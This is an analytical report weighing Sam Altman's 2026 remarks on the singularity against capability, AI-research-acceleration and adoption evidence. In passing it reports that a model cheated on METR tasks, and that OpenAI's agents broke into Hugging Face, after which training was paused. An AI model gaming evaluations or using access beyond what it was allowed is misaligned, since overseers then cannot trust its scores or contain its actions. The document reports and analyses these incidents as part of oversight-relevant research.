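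By July 2026 he was saying that he was not at all pessimistic about jobs, for three reasons: AI is very good at some things and poor at others, human skills complement it, and people prefer to deal with people. In October, on John Collison's podcast Cheeky Pint (transcribed as *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*), he criticised his own field for painting a future in which an ordinary person thinks, "I will have no job". He was certainly emphasising job losses less than in 2023, but he had no specific forecast to revise, because he had never said how many jobs would go or by when.

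### The goals for automating research

OpenAI's clearest dates are for automating AI research. In October 2025, Altman announced internal goals of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that the company might completely fail to meet them. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI said it had met the intern goal and was still aiming for the researcher by March 2028.

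A goal isn't quite a forecast. To make people work harder, a manager may set a date that she thinks the team has a one-in-three chance of meeting. OpenAI also decided for itself what counted as an intern and whether it had built one. Still, the 2028 date is some evidence of what Altman meant in August. If "too ambitious on timelines" had covered the automation of research, OpenAI would have had good reason to postpone that date when September came, and it didn't.

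Altman now wants AI laboratories to agree on limits to how fast AI may improve itself. Such an agreement might require OpenAI to deliberately miss its target date for an automated researcher, and the delay would then be weak evidence that Altman had been too optimistic.

### Three days after the singularity remark

On 28 July 2026, three days after the Relentless episode, the investor Patrick O'Shaughnessy released an interview with Altman on his podcast, Invest Like the Best. 龙 translated much of it for the financial site Wallstreetcn in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. Altman said that AGI was very close and that he found it hard to name things OpenAI's GPT-5.6 couldn't do. But he also said that models don't keep learning as they work and can't do complicated physical tasks on their own.

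So he thought that the world was in the singularity but had not quite reached AGI. That is possible if the singularity is gradual, but not on Good's version, because a machine that surpasses people at everything must also match them. The University of Sydney's experts had given the lack of continual learning as a reason to deny that the singularity had begun. Altman evidently agreed that the models lacked it, but disagreed about what "singularity" means.

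His remarks about money fit less well with what he told Senra less than four weeks later, that "we've all been too ambitious". He said that in early 2025 OpenAI was buying enormous amounts of computing power and worried that customers wouldn't pay for it, so it expanded into consumer apps and media to have some use for the chips if revenue came slowly. In hindsight he found this absurd, because revenue across the industry had grown more steeply than anyone expected. He even thought OpenAI had bet too little on computing power.

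Altman's July interview on its own would suggest that adoption was ahead of schedule. The most likely explanation for the difference between his two remarks is that a company can spend a lot on AI without changing much. For example, if an insurance company gives Codex to its forty programmers and they use it all day, OpenAI earns good money, but the claims department works exactly as it did in 2019. The 10 percent figure that Altman gave Collison also supports this explanation. The two remarks also start from different expectations. In 2023 Altman expected customers to change quickly, while in early 2025 OpenAI feared that they wouldn't pay enough. The actual outcome could easily fall between those expectations.

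Even with this explanation, "all" still seems too sweeping. If revenue beat everyone's forecast, at least one timeline for the use of AI was too cautious.

Robots may be an exception to Altman's good record on capability. In *The Gentle Singularity* he wrote that robots able to do real-world tasks might arrive in 2027. He told O'Shaughnessy to expect a moment like the launch of ChatGPT in two to three years, or 2028 to 2029, when ordinary people would type an instruction and watch a robot carry it out. That milestone is more demanding, so he may not have changed his mind. If he did, he had pushed back a capability timeline too, before he spoke to Senra.

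The October interview has a clearer example of the gap between what models can do and what people use them for. John Collison asked why it had taken so long to find serious bugs in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Altman said that the models had kept improving, but also that people "just hadn't really used them to go look at everything out there". People could have run that search without leaving a supplier they preferred. OpenAI's own staff, by contrast, rely heavily on the models. Altman described a day when Codex stopped working and the company glimpsed what it would be like if its engineers could no longer write code themselves.

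### "In" the singularity or "on the eve" of it

On 6 December 2026 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz released an interview with Altman on its podcast, The a16z Show. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI CEO says humanity on 'eve of singularity'* (2026) quotes him as agreeing with San Francisco's tech crowd that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity", and also mentions his July remark.

Altman's July remarks conflict more directly with his December remarks than with his August ones. He used the phrase "in the singularity" in July and "on the eve of the singularity" in December, but a period that is already under way cannot also be about to begin. In the spring, Collison had told Altman that Stripe had "kind of arbitrarily decided" that the singularity began on 1 January 2026. Altman called this a reasonable guess and said, "I won't fight it." Taken literally, his statements mean that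 the singularity began in January, was under way in July and had not yet begun in December.

Everything else Altman said in the autumn suggests that if he changed his mind, it was not because AI had disappointed him. The Navier–Stokes result had surprised him by coming early. According to a Chinese translation on the portal ifeng, he said in December that almost nobody in AI or mathematics had foreseen at the start of the year what the models could do by the end of it.

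Altman may have been using a stricter definition in December, when he described full recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a step nobody had taken yet. Sanders quotes him as saying that his confidence that "we push the button on full RSI and nothing goes wrong" was "not super-high". If the singularity requires full RSI, he was right in December and wrong in July. That would also count against Zahn's reading of the July remark, since Altman would be unlikely to announce in July that AI could improve itself without people and then discuss in December whether to let it.

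But he didn't keep to a strict definition even within the December interview. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as asking, "How are we supposed to live through the singularity?" He then asked what daily life would be like "now that AI can do discovery at this incredible rate", which sounds like a description of the present. In one ifeng translation, he says that the strangest part of living through the singularity so far is what it does to his sense of time. The other ifeng translation refers only to a great upheaval at that point, so he may not have used the word "singularity" there.

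Altman was therefore most likely using the word "singularity" loosely. He mentioned it in passing while explaining why he likes his work in July, going along with an interviewer's joke in spring, and comparing San Francisco's view of the economy with Wall Street's in December. Loose use would mean he did not seriously contradict himself. But if "in the singularity" and "on the eve of the singularity" can describe the same state of the world, the July remark is weak evidence of how far AI has come, and his remarks about theorems and robots are better evidence.

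### Forecasting the economy in December

The comparison with Wall Street led Altman to say that it was "hard to continue to price things in the traditional way". His example, reported in Anadolu Ajansı's *OpenAI CEO'su Altman, insanlığın teknolojik tekillik döneminin eşiğinde olduğunu söyledi*, was computer chips. An investor normally values a chip by the income it will earn over several years. If a superintelligence designs far better computing hardware next year, today's chips lose most of their value. But they could be worth more if, for instance, demand for computing power grows faster than anyone can build the new hardware. So even an investor who knew exactly how fast AI will improve might not know whether to buy chips.

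Altman suggested studying startups with three founders and many AI agents to see what the future economy will look like. This fits his view in August that established firms change slowly while new ones multiply. Such startups provide little evidence of when the change will reach an established company with 30,000 employees.

He also said that AI was "massively deflationary" and that GDP, the total value of what an economy produces, "may go down" while people's quality of life goes up a lot. Suppose a family pays an accountant $1,000 for a tax return, and an AI system will do it for $5. If the family switches to the AI system and saves the difference, its spending falls by $995, but it still has its tax return. Statisticians try to correct for falling prices, but this is hard when a product is new or nearly free.

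The argument is sound within its limits, but it removes economic growth as the most obvious test of his forecasts. In his 2025 interview with Abram, he imagined how odd it would feel to watch the economy grow so fast. If a shrinking economy would also fit his view, he needs to name another measure. He did predict that the common cold would be a thing of the past, which a doctor could at least check, but he gave no year.

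Altman said that people in 2000 could predict 2020 fairly accurately, and that people in 2020 could still more or less predict 2025, but that he now can't say with any confidence what will happen in 2029. He overstates how well people in 2000 could predict 2020, since few of them expected the smartphone or the pandemic. But his inability to predict 2029 is the kind of forecasting failure that Vinge expected, and nearly the reverse of the one Altman had admitted in August.

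In the same conversation, Altman came close to stating the two-clocks reading. He told Ben Horowitz, a founder of Andreessen Horowitz, that machines develop on machine time while people still live on human time. He was talking about risk rather than sales, since they had been discussing whether the world could replace its encryption before AI models broke it. As at Stanford, he treated human slowness as a danger. He also said that people find AI easier to pick up than any earlier technology, and that a child or an 85-year-old can do something impressive with it almost immediately. That doesn't refute what he told Senra, because a person can learn to use ChatGPT in an afternoon and still do her job the old way for years, but it makes ignorance a less likely cause of the delay.

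### The forecasts and their outcomes

His clearest misses concern companies, while several of his forecasts about capability came true on time or sooner than he expected:

| Date | Where | Forecast | Type | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, recalled in August 2026 | David Senra | GPT-4 would quickly disrupt the software business | Adoption | Wrong, as he admitted |
| May 2023 | Joint post with Brockman and Sutskever | AI might outdo experts in most fields within ten years | Capability | Open until 2033 |
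| January 2024 | Davos, in VentureBeat | AGI will change the world and jobs less than people think | Adoption, jobs | Open; people still dispute whether AGI is here |
| December 2024 | DealBook Summit, in The Verge | AGI will come sooner than most people think and matter less | Capability, adoption | Open, for the same reason |
| January 2025 | *Reflections* | Agents may join the workforce in 2025 and change companies' output | Capability, adoption | Right about agents for coding; too early for most other work |
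| February 2025 | *Three Observations* | People will spend 2025 much as they spent 2024 | Adoption | Right |
| June 2025 | *The Gentle Singularity* | Systems with novel insights, likely in 2026 | Capability | Right |
| June 2025 | *The Gentle Singularity* | Robots that do real-world tasks, perhaps in 2027 | Capability | Open; in July 2026 he expected the big public moment in two to three years |
| August 2025 | Cleo Abram, in The Singju Post | Most people will accept by late 2027 that AI has made a significant discovery outside mathematics | Capability | Open |
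| August 2025 | Cleo Abram, in The Singju Post | Some classes of jobs will disappear | Jobs | No date |
| October 2025 | OpenAI's internal goals | Automated research intern by September 2026 | Research automation | Met, according to OpenAI |
| October 2025 | OpenAI's internal goals | Automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Research automation | Open; OpenAI has kept the date |
| July 2026 | Invest Like the Best, in 龙 | AGI is very close | Capability | Brockman declared the "AGI era" in September; Altman called such disputes pedantic |
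| August 2026 | David Senra | A boom in new small businesses is about to begin | Adoption | No date |
| December 2026 | The a16z Show, in Sanders | GDP may fall while life gets much better | Output | No date |

Several of these forecasts are hard to prove wrong because they use words like "may" and "likely", and the ones with no date can't be proved wrong at all. The pattern could also arise partly because it is easier to tell that a theorem has been proved than that a company has been reorganised. Even so, the most specific forecast Altman got wrong, in *Reflections*, was wrong mainly about companies. That error is a real example in favour of the walkback reading, and it fits the two-clocks reading only if he was not keeping the two clocks separate in January 2025.

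### What a chief executive's statements can show

Altman made most of these forecasts while trying to raise money, hire researchers or calm governments, and OpenAI is now preparing to sell shares to the public. A critic could dismiss both remarks as sales pitches that Altman would have made whether or not they were true, which would make them weak evidence.

Altman's defenders can point out that slow adoption is bad for OpenAI. He told Collison that the company could be a "forever low margin" business as long as it was huge and growing fast. Such a business needs an enormous number of customers soon, so he has little reason to tell investors that customers change slowly unless he believes it.

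This defence is good but not decisive. By August 2026 most software companies clearly still had their customers, so he could hardly have denied what he admitted. He also gave no new date for investors to discount, and there may be a legal reason for that. US law protects companies from some lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, but not over forecasts made in connection with an initial public offering, so a careful lawyer would probably prefer "too ambitious on timelines" to a specific date such as "2031".

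The same problem affects his call for limits on AI. In December he described himself as a "natural-born tech accelerationist" who had come to this conclusion with regret, and he told Fortune that safety must come before business pressure. A limit would set OpenAI back, but a limit on every laboratory would also hold back its rivals, which suits whoever is ahead. Altman seems to know how this looks, since he told O'Shaughnessy that a slowdown must not appear to be collusion between the leading laboratories or an attempt to have the rules written in their favour.

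OpenAI's spending is harder to dismiss. Around the time Altman wrote in *Reflections* that agents might change companies within the year, OpenAI was, by his account, expanding into apps and media in case revenue came slowly. So the company took slow adoption seriously long before August 2026, while Altman was publicly suggesting the opposite. He had reasons to present an unfocused year as prudence, but the products did exist. 虎嗅网 lists the video app Sora and the browser Atlas among those OpenAI has since dropped.

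## Measurements of capability and of AI doing AI research

Altman offered no measurements in July to support his claim that the singularity had begun. Other people have measured how capable AI systems are, and in 2026 they also tried to measure how much those systems speed up the building of the next ones. The evidence about AI research matters more for his claim, because Good, Vinge and Altman all expect AI to help make better AI.

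### The length of task an agent can finish

The best-known measure of capability comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, times them, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human professional, at which the agent should have a 50 percent chance of success.

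METR gets this number by fitting a curve to the agent's successes and failures. If t is the time a person needs for a task and h is the agent's horizon, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. An agent with a horizon of 8 hours and b = 1 would have an 80 percent chance at a 2-hour task and a 20 percent chance at a 32-hour one.

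The 8 hours describe how hard the task is, and the agent may finish much sooner. They don't mean that the agent can do an employee's daily work. METR compares its tasks to work that a new hire or freelancer could do without knowing the company, and a computer can score the answers. Most jobs involve other people and have no automatic score.

METR (2026) put the doubling time of the horizon at about seven months for 2019 to 2025, or slightly more than a tripling each year. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of the same data, puts it at about 4.3 months, or almost sevenfold growth a year. But as the title suggests, the data fit both steady exponential growth and something faster, so they can't show whether the growth rate is rising.

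The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculates the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of human time. It finds that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model that improved steadily would seem to leap forward as its horizon rose from 2 minutes to 30.

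By the summer of 2026 the best models were also nearly too capable for the test to measure. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In June, a month before Altman spoke to Morse, METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated on some tasks. The model's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as success. METR didn't consider any of these numbers robust.

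METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays a report in MIT Technology Review that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse at tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

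Designing a useful test is an ordinary part of AI research, so this result bears directly on whether AI can do that research alone. A plausible explanation is the way developers improve models. They largely reward models for correct answers, which works well if a computer can check the answer in seconds, but nobody can check that quickly whether a research direction was worth choosing.

### ARC-AGI-3 and mathematics

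ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system handles unfamiliar tasks by placing it in small, game-like environments without instructions, where it has to work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all the environments and the best models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent with the standard test setup and 100 percent with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, he gave a standard score of 79 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

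That is very fast progress on a test that its makers designed to be hard for AI. The 30-point gap between Astra's two scores shows how much a score depends on the software around the model. OpenAI had earlier raised GPT-5.6's score by changing two settings, so that the model kept its earlier reasoning and could compress a long history. The higher score is more useful for judging what a model can do, but the rise since March probably reflects better setups as well as better models.

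Gregory Lewis objects to inferring the speed of AI progress from such scores. In *General capability* (Lewis, 2026), he argues that words like "exponential" or "big leap" make sense only on a scale whose units are all the same size, like degrees Celsius. No measure of AI capability has such units. We can't tell from the percentages whether going from 1 to 70 percent on ARC-AGI-3 is a larger improvement than going from 70 to 100. If Lewis is right, nobody can show from test scores alone that capability is accelerating, and whether a curve like Altman's is "smooth" depends on the choice of axis.

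Mathematics partly avoids this problem, because a conjecture that experts failed to settle for decades was hard on any scale. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. According to the conjecture, if a map built from polynomials passes a certain test everywhere, it has an inverse that is also built from polynomials. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the example is extremely quick to check but that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it. The Navier–Stokes result came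 by September.

These results show that AI can now reach the frontier of at least one science. They don't establish a success rate, because the public seldom hears about the conjectures that models failed to resolve. People also contributed to some of the results. Clark said in Bangkok that AI supplied core insights "in many cases", which implies that in others it didn't. A proof is also about the easiest research product to check, so AI could succeed in mathematics and still fail at designing a useful test.

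### How OpenAI's agents do at research

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on agents doing AI research. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026, covers how much OpenAI's researchers use agents, how they spend their time, and the resulting code, experiments and scores on a capability index. It studied ordinary work and had no control group. Researchers chose which tasks to give agents, and OpenAI estimated how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent had completed it without help.

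Agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October, up from 23 percent in March, and 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The rate for the shorter tasks could have doubled without any improvement in the models if researchers had learned to keep the hard tasks for themselves, whereas the figures would understate the improvement if researchers had become more ambitious. OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), found that researchers were increasingly delegating higher-level and longer tasks, so it seems more likely that they had become more ambitious.

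Success varied widely with the type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for inference and serving (the software that runs a finished model for its users). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) described this in its headline as stumbling on "core software engineering", which is too broad, because the 25 percent covers one demanding specialty and agents write plenty of other code well.

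The September report also showed that, until June, all the agents in OpenAI's research organisation together ran for fewer hours than its people worked. By mid-August they put in 3.1 workdays for every human workday. So when Altman spoke to Morse, agents had only recently begun to put in more hours than the researchers. But eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that 3.1 times the running time needn't mean 3.1 times as much scientific output. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed a person to step in at least once, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote. One internal help channel became less active, apparently because researchers now ask an agent why their experiment has crashed.

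### From faster tasks to faster research

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. Agents take over a share f of the work and do it s times as fast, while people do the rest at their old pace. The project now takes 100 × ((1 − f) + f/s) days, so the speed-up is

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. With f = 0.46 and s = 10, the project takes 58.6 days, and research goes about 1.7 times as fast. Even with infinitely fast agents, the project would take 54 days, a speed-up of about 1.85 times. Nearly all of that time would go to work done by people, which is what OpenAI means when it warns that the least automatable tasks will become the bottleneck.

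The example is only illustrative, because OpenAI's 46 percent is the success rate on tasks of a certain length that researchers chose to give to agents, not a share of research time. It leaves out the work researchers kept, such as deciding what to try, and the days they spend waiting for a training run. If half of research time went into tasks that people would give to agents, and agents succeeded at 46 percent of those, f would be 0.23 and even infinitely fast agents would speed up research by only 30 percent. Checking an agent's work also takes time, which lowers s.

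| Share of work automated (f) | Speed-up if agents are 10 times as fast | Speed-up if agents are infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 1.26 | 1.30 |
| 0.46 | 1.71 | 1.85 |
| 0.90 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 100 |

A laboratory that automates 90 percent of its work gets much less than 90 percent of the possible speed-up, so its progress may look fairly normal until shortly before full automation. By this arithmetic, a modest speed-up today is weak evidence against a large one later.

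The formula assumes that people keep doing the same work, which limits its use in practice. An Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. The extra experiments may lead to discoveries that people would otherwise have missed, or they may use up computing power without producing anything useful.

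### Ten times the code, twice the progress

Anthropic's figures show the same gap between tasks and results. Clark said in Bangkok that the company's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as in its first four years. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. Yet METR estimates that the improvement of Anthropic's models has sped up about twofold. The formula can reconcile these numbers. If agents sped up 56 percent of the work tenfold and left the rest unchanged, research would go twice as fast. Lines of code are also a poor measure of progress, since an agent can easily write a thousand lines where a careful programmer would write fifty.

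METR's estimate comes from the closest look outsiders have had inside a leading laboratory. Between August and October, its staff spent eleven weeks interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and examining scores for unreleased models, along with data on computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models.

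The public part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on this index about 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95 percent confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure falls to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

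A figure of 1.1 would be a small increase in pace, and 2.9 would be nearly a tripling. METR's judgement that the pace has doubled therefore rests partly on evidence that readers can't see, and METR said that a rate of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised it. Lewis's objection also applies, because a point on the index in 2026 may not represent the same amount of ability as a point in 2024. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. That claim is too broad, because METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks.

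Something other than AI could have caused the increase. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't explain it. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other factors had mattered more in late 2025. At that 80 percent share, if the pace had doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times its original level. One employee METR interviewed thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

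### Controlled trials

Controlled trials can separate the effect of AI from the effect of hiring, though so far only on a small scale. In METR's 2025 trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, programmers were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each task. They took 19 percent longer with AI, yet afterwards they believed that it had made them faster. The AI tools they used are now far out of date, but their mistake is a good reason to be wary of a poll in which people say they work 12 times faster.

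It's also a reason to be wary of a survey in OpenAI's November report. The median researcher said they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents. Taken literally, that means 60 percent of the team with agents would be worth as much as the whole team without them, so agents would make each person about 1.7 times as productive. That is close to the other estimates, but the question was hypothetical. In May, METR (2026) had already reviewed an Anthropic risk report and judged that a staff survey about AI use provided little evidence, partly because its sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

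The newest trial is METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November. METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of their own working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts an already trained model for a particular purpose.) Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

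Everyone in this trial had an AI model, so the 1.8 figure measures how much better one model is than another and can't be compared directly with the 19 percent slowdown. METR first measured Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so AI became much more useful for this task in less than a year. But the task suits AI unusually well, because the score is a measured time. A trial in which people had to decide what to research might have turned out quite differently.

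### When the loop would speed up by itself

A steady speed-up of 1.8 is valuable to a laboratory, but it doesn't lead to an explosion. For the loop to keep accelerating without outside help, each doubling of research effort must more than double research productivity. Economists often call the number of productivity doublings per doubling of effort r, so r must be greater than 1.

To see why, suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and that the first doubling of cumulative research effort takes 12 months. The next doubling needs twice as much effort, but the AI researchers are now 2^r times as productive, so it takes 12 × 2/2^r months. If r = 1.5, the next doubling takes about 8.5 months and the one after that takes 6. If r = 1, every doubling takes 12 months. If r = 0.5, the next two take about 17 and 24 months, and progress gradually slows as good ideas become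 harder to find.

In reality, people still do part of the research and don't become more productive at the same rate, so the condition is harder to satisfy. More chips would make it easier, but someone has to pay for them, probably out of revenue.

None of the figures for OpenAI and Anthropic is an estimate of r. A doubled pace doesn't prove that r is above 1, since a company could gain a good deal once by handing its routine work to agents and then gain little more. The most relevant finding is that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts a lot of weight on this finding but notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. METR also made the finding while agents do some of the research, which doesn't show that there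 will be no bottleneck once they do all of it.

If r is above 1, the consequences could be large. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports that some economic models predict automated AI research would compress many years of progress into months.

Forecasters now think this might happen sooner. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the November assessment that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data and projected that AI would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and nearly fully automate it by the end of that year. His extrapolation assumes that the last part of the work, which requires the most judgement, will be no harder to automate than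 the first. METR's failed test designs give some reason to doubt that.

### Clark's case and the evidence against a runaway loop

In his Bangkok lecture, Clark connected the singularity with an old worry among economists. He said that for half a century most countries have employed more and more researchers while each researcher has produced less, because new ideas seem to be getting harder to find. AI changes this by adding research labour without any country having to educate more people. As examples from several sciences, he said that researchers have used AI to design viruses from scratch and to find drug candidates, and that AI systems increasingly run laboratory equipment on their own. He was most impressed that the same underlying technology, and mostly a single type of model, did all of this.

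Clark has a good argument that science will speed up, but it doesn't show that the speedup will be self-reinforcing. The declining productivity he described is the same effect that keeps r low. If the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough, adding artificial researchers will speed up progress for a while before it levels off, as adding human researchers did. He would also need to show that AI research is an exception, or that AI's abilities grow faster than the difficulty of the problems. His strongest evidence for that is the code his colleagues write, but METR's results suggest that a tenfold increase in code accompanies roughly a twofold increase in progress.

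Clark did not claim in the lecture that AI research no longer involved people. In the September report, OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue (covered in Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). In June, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to test Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and found an advance roughly in line with the trend. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In an open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on.

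People can also still stop the loop. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In August it restricted its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power used for Astra-class experiments fell by 59 percent within a week. But more work on other models offset about 85 percent of that drop, so the restriction did little to reduce the total amount of research.

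Still, some of the evidence against a runaway loop is older than the evidence for acceleration. METR tested Mythos 5 in June, before it saw the internal data that changed its view. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July, ten days before the Relentless episode came out, had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, although it agreed that catastrophic risks from them were low. Altman was talking about the world in general and METR was writing about a competitor, but the date makes it harder to argue that he had no basis for his remarks.

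### Which singularity the measurements support

The measurements rule out Good's version for now, because it requires AI to surpass people at everything, and the models can't design one useful test for METR's staff. Kurzweil's version is also unmet, since it requires people to merge with AI, which none of these studies examine.

Vinge's version is harder to judge. Events in 2026 outran some expert forecasts, including Greenblatt's. METR has also had trouble building tests fast enough to keep up with the models, as one would expect early in such a period. But Vinge's version requires smarter-than-human intelligence to drive progress, and people at both companies still choose the direction. Some of the old models also still work. An exponential trend that METR first published in 2025 still describes some capabilities reasonably well, and simply extending it would have given better forecasts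 than many experts made.

The evidence best fits Altman's gradual version. The success rates at OpenAI, the trial with Fable 5 and METR's work at Anthropic all support his prediction that AI tools would help to build better AI. The evidence is weaker for his prediction of an ever steeper curve, because the estimates for Anthropic start at 1.1 and Lewis may be right that no axis can show acceleration. Clark's weaker definition holds in parts of mathematics and software, where people already struggle to keep up, but nobody has yet shown that it holds for science as a whole. So Altman's July remark is defensible if he meant a partial loop that people still direct. That loop perhaps doubles the speed of research at one leading laboratory, and it would be compatible with almost any speed of change in the rest of the economy.

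## Data on adoption, revenue and jobs

Altman's August remark was about how fast companies and their customers change, but the best-known figures on AI adoption measure use by individuals. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*, published at the end of September, reported 1.2 billion weekly users. ChatGPT had more than 800 million a year earlier, up from 100 million in 2023, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman*. Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users by late October 2026, up from 650 million the year before, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*. Adoption by individuals does not look slow, since about one person in seven now uses an OpenAI product in a given week, less than four years after ChatGPT came out.

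Someone who asks Gemini for one recipe a month counts as a monthly user, though. Many people also use both products, so the two figures can't simply be added together. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) classified a large sample of messages and found that by mid-2025 more than 70 percent had nothing to do with work, up from about half in mid-2024. People have started using agents at work since then, so the share may have changed. But even a billion people using chatbots outside work would be consistent with Altman's remark to Senra that people "keep buying from the same company", because they could all work for employers that do so.

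### Firms that use AI and firms that have changed

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of American businesses whether they have used AI in any business function during the past two weeks. From December 2025 to early May 2026, between 17 and 20 percent said yes, and between 20 and 23 percent expected to be using it within six months, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

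The trend is harder to read than the level because the survey question changed. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services". A bakery whose owner writes adverts with a chatbot could truthfully have answered no in October and yes in December, so joining the two series produces a jump that comes partly from the new question. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, avoids this problem by using only the old wording, and calculates that the share of firms using AI grew by 68 percent, from a low base, in the year to September 2025.

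Most American businesses are also very small, which lowers the percentage. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that 18 percent of firms used AI around the turn of the year, and that these firms accounted for 32 percent of employment. Suppose nine shops have 10 employees each and one factory has 110. If only the factory uses AI, adoption is 10 percent by number of firms but 55 percent by employment.

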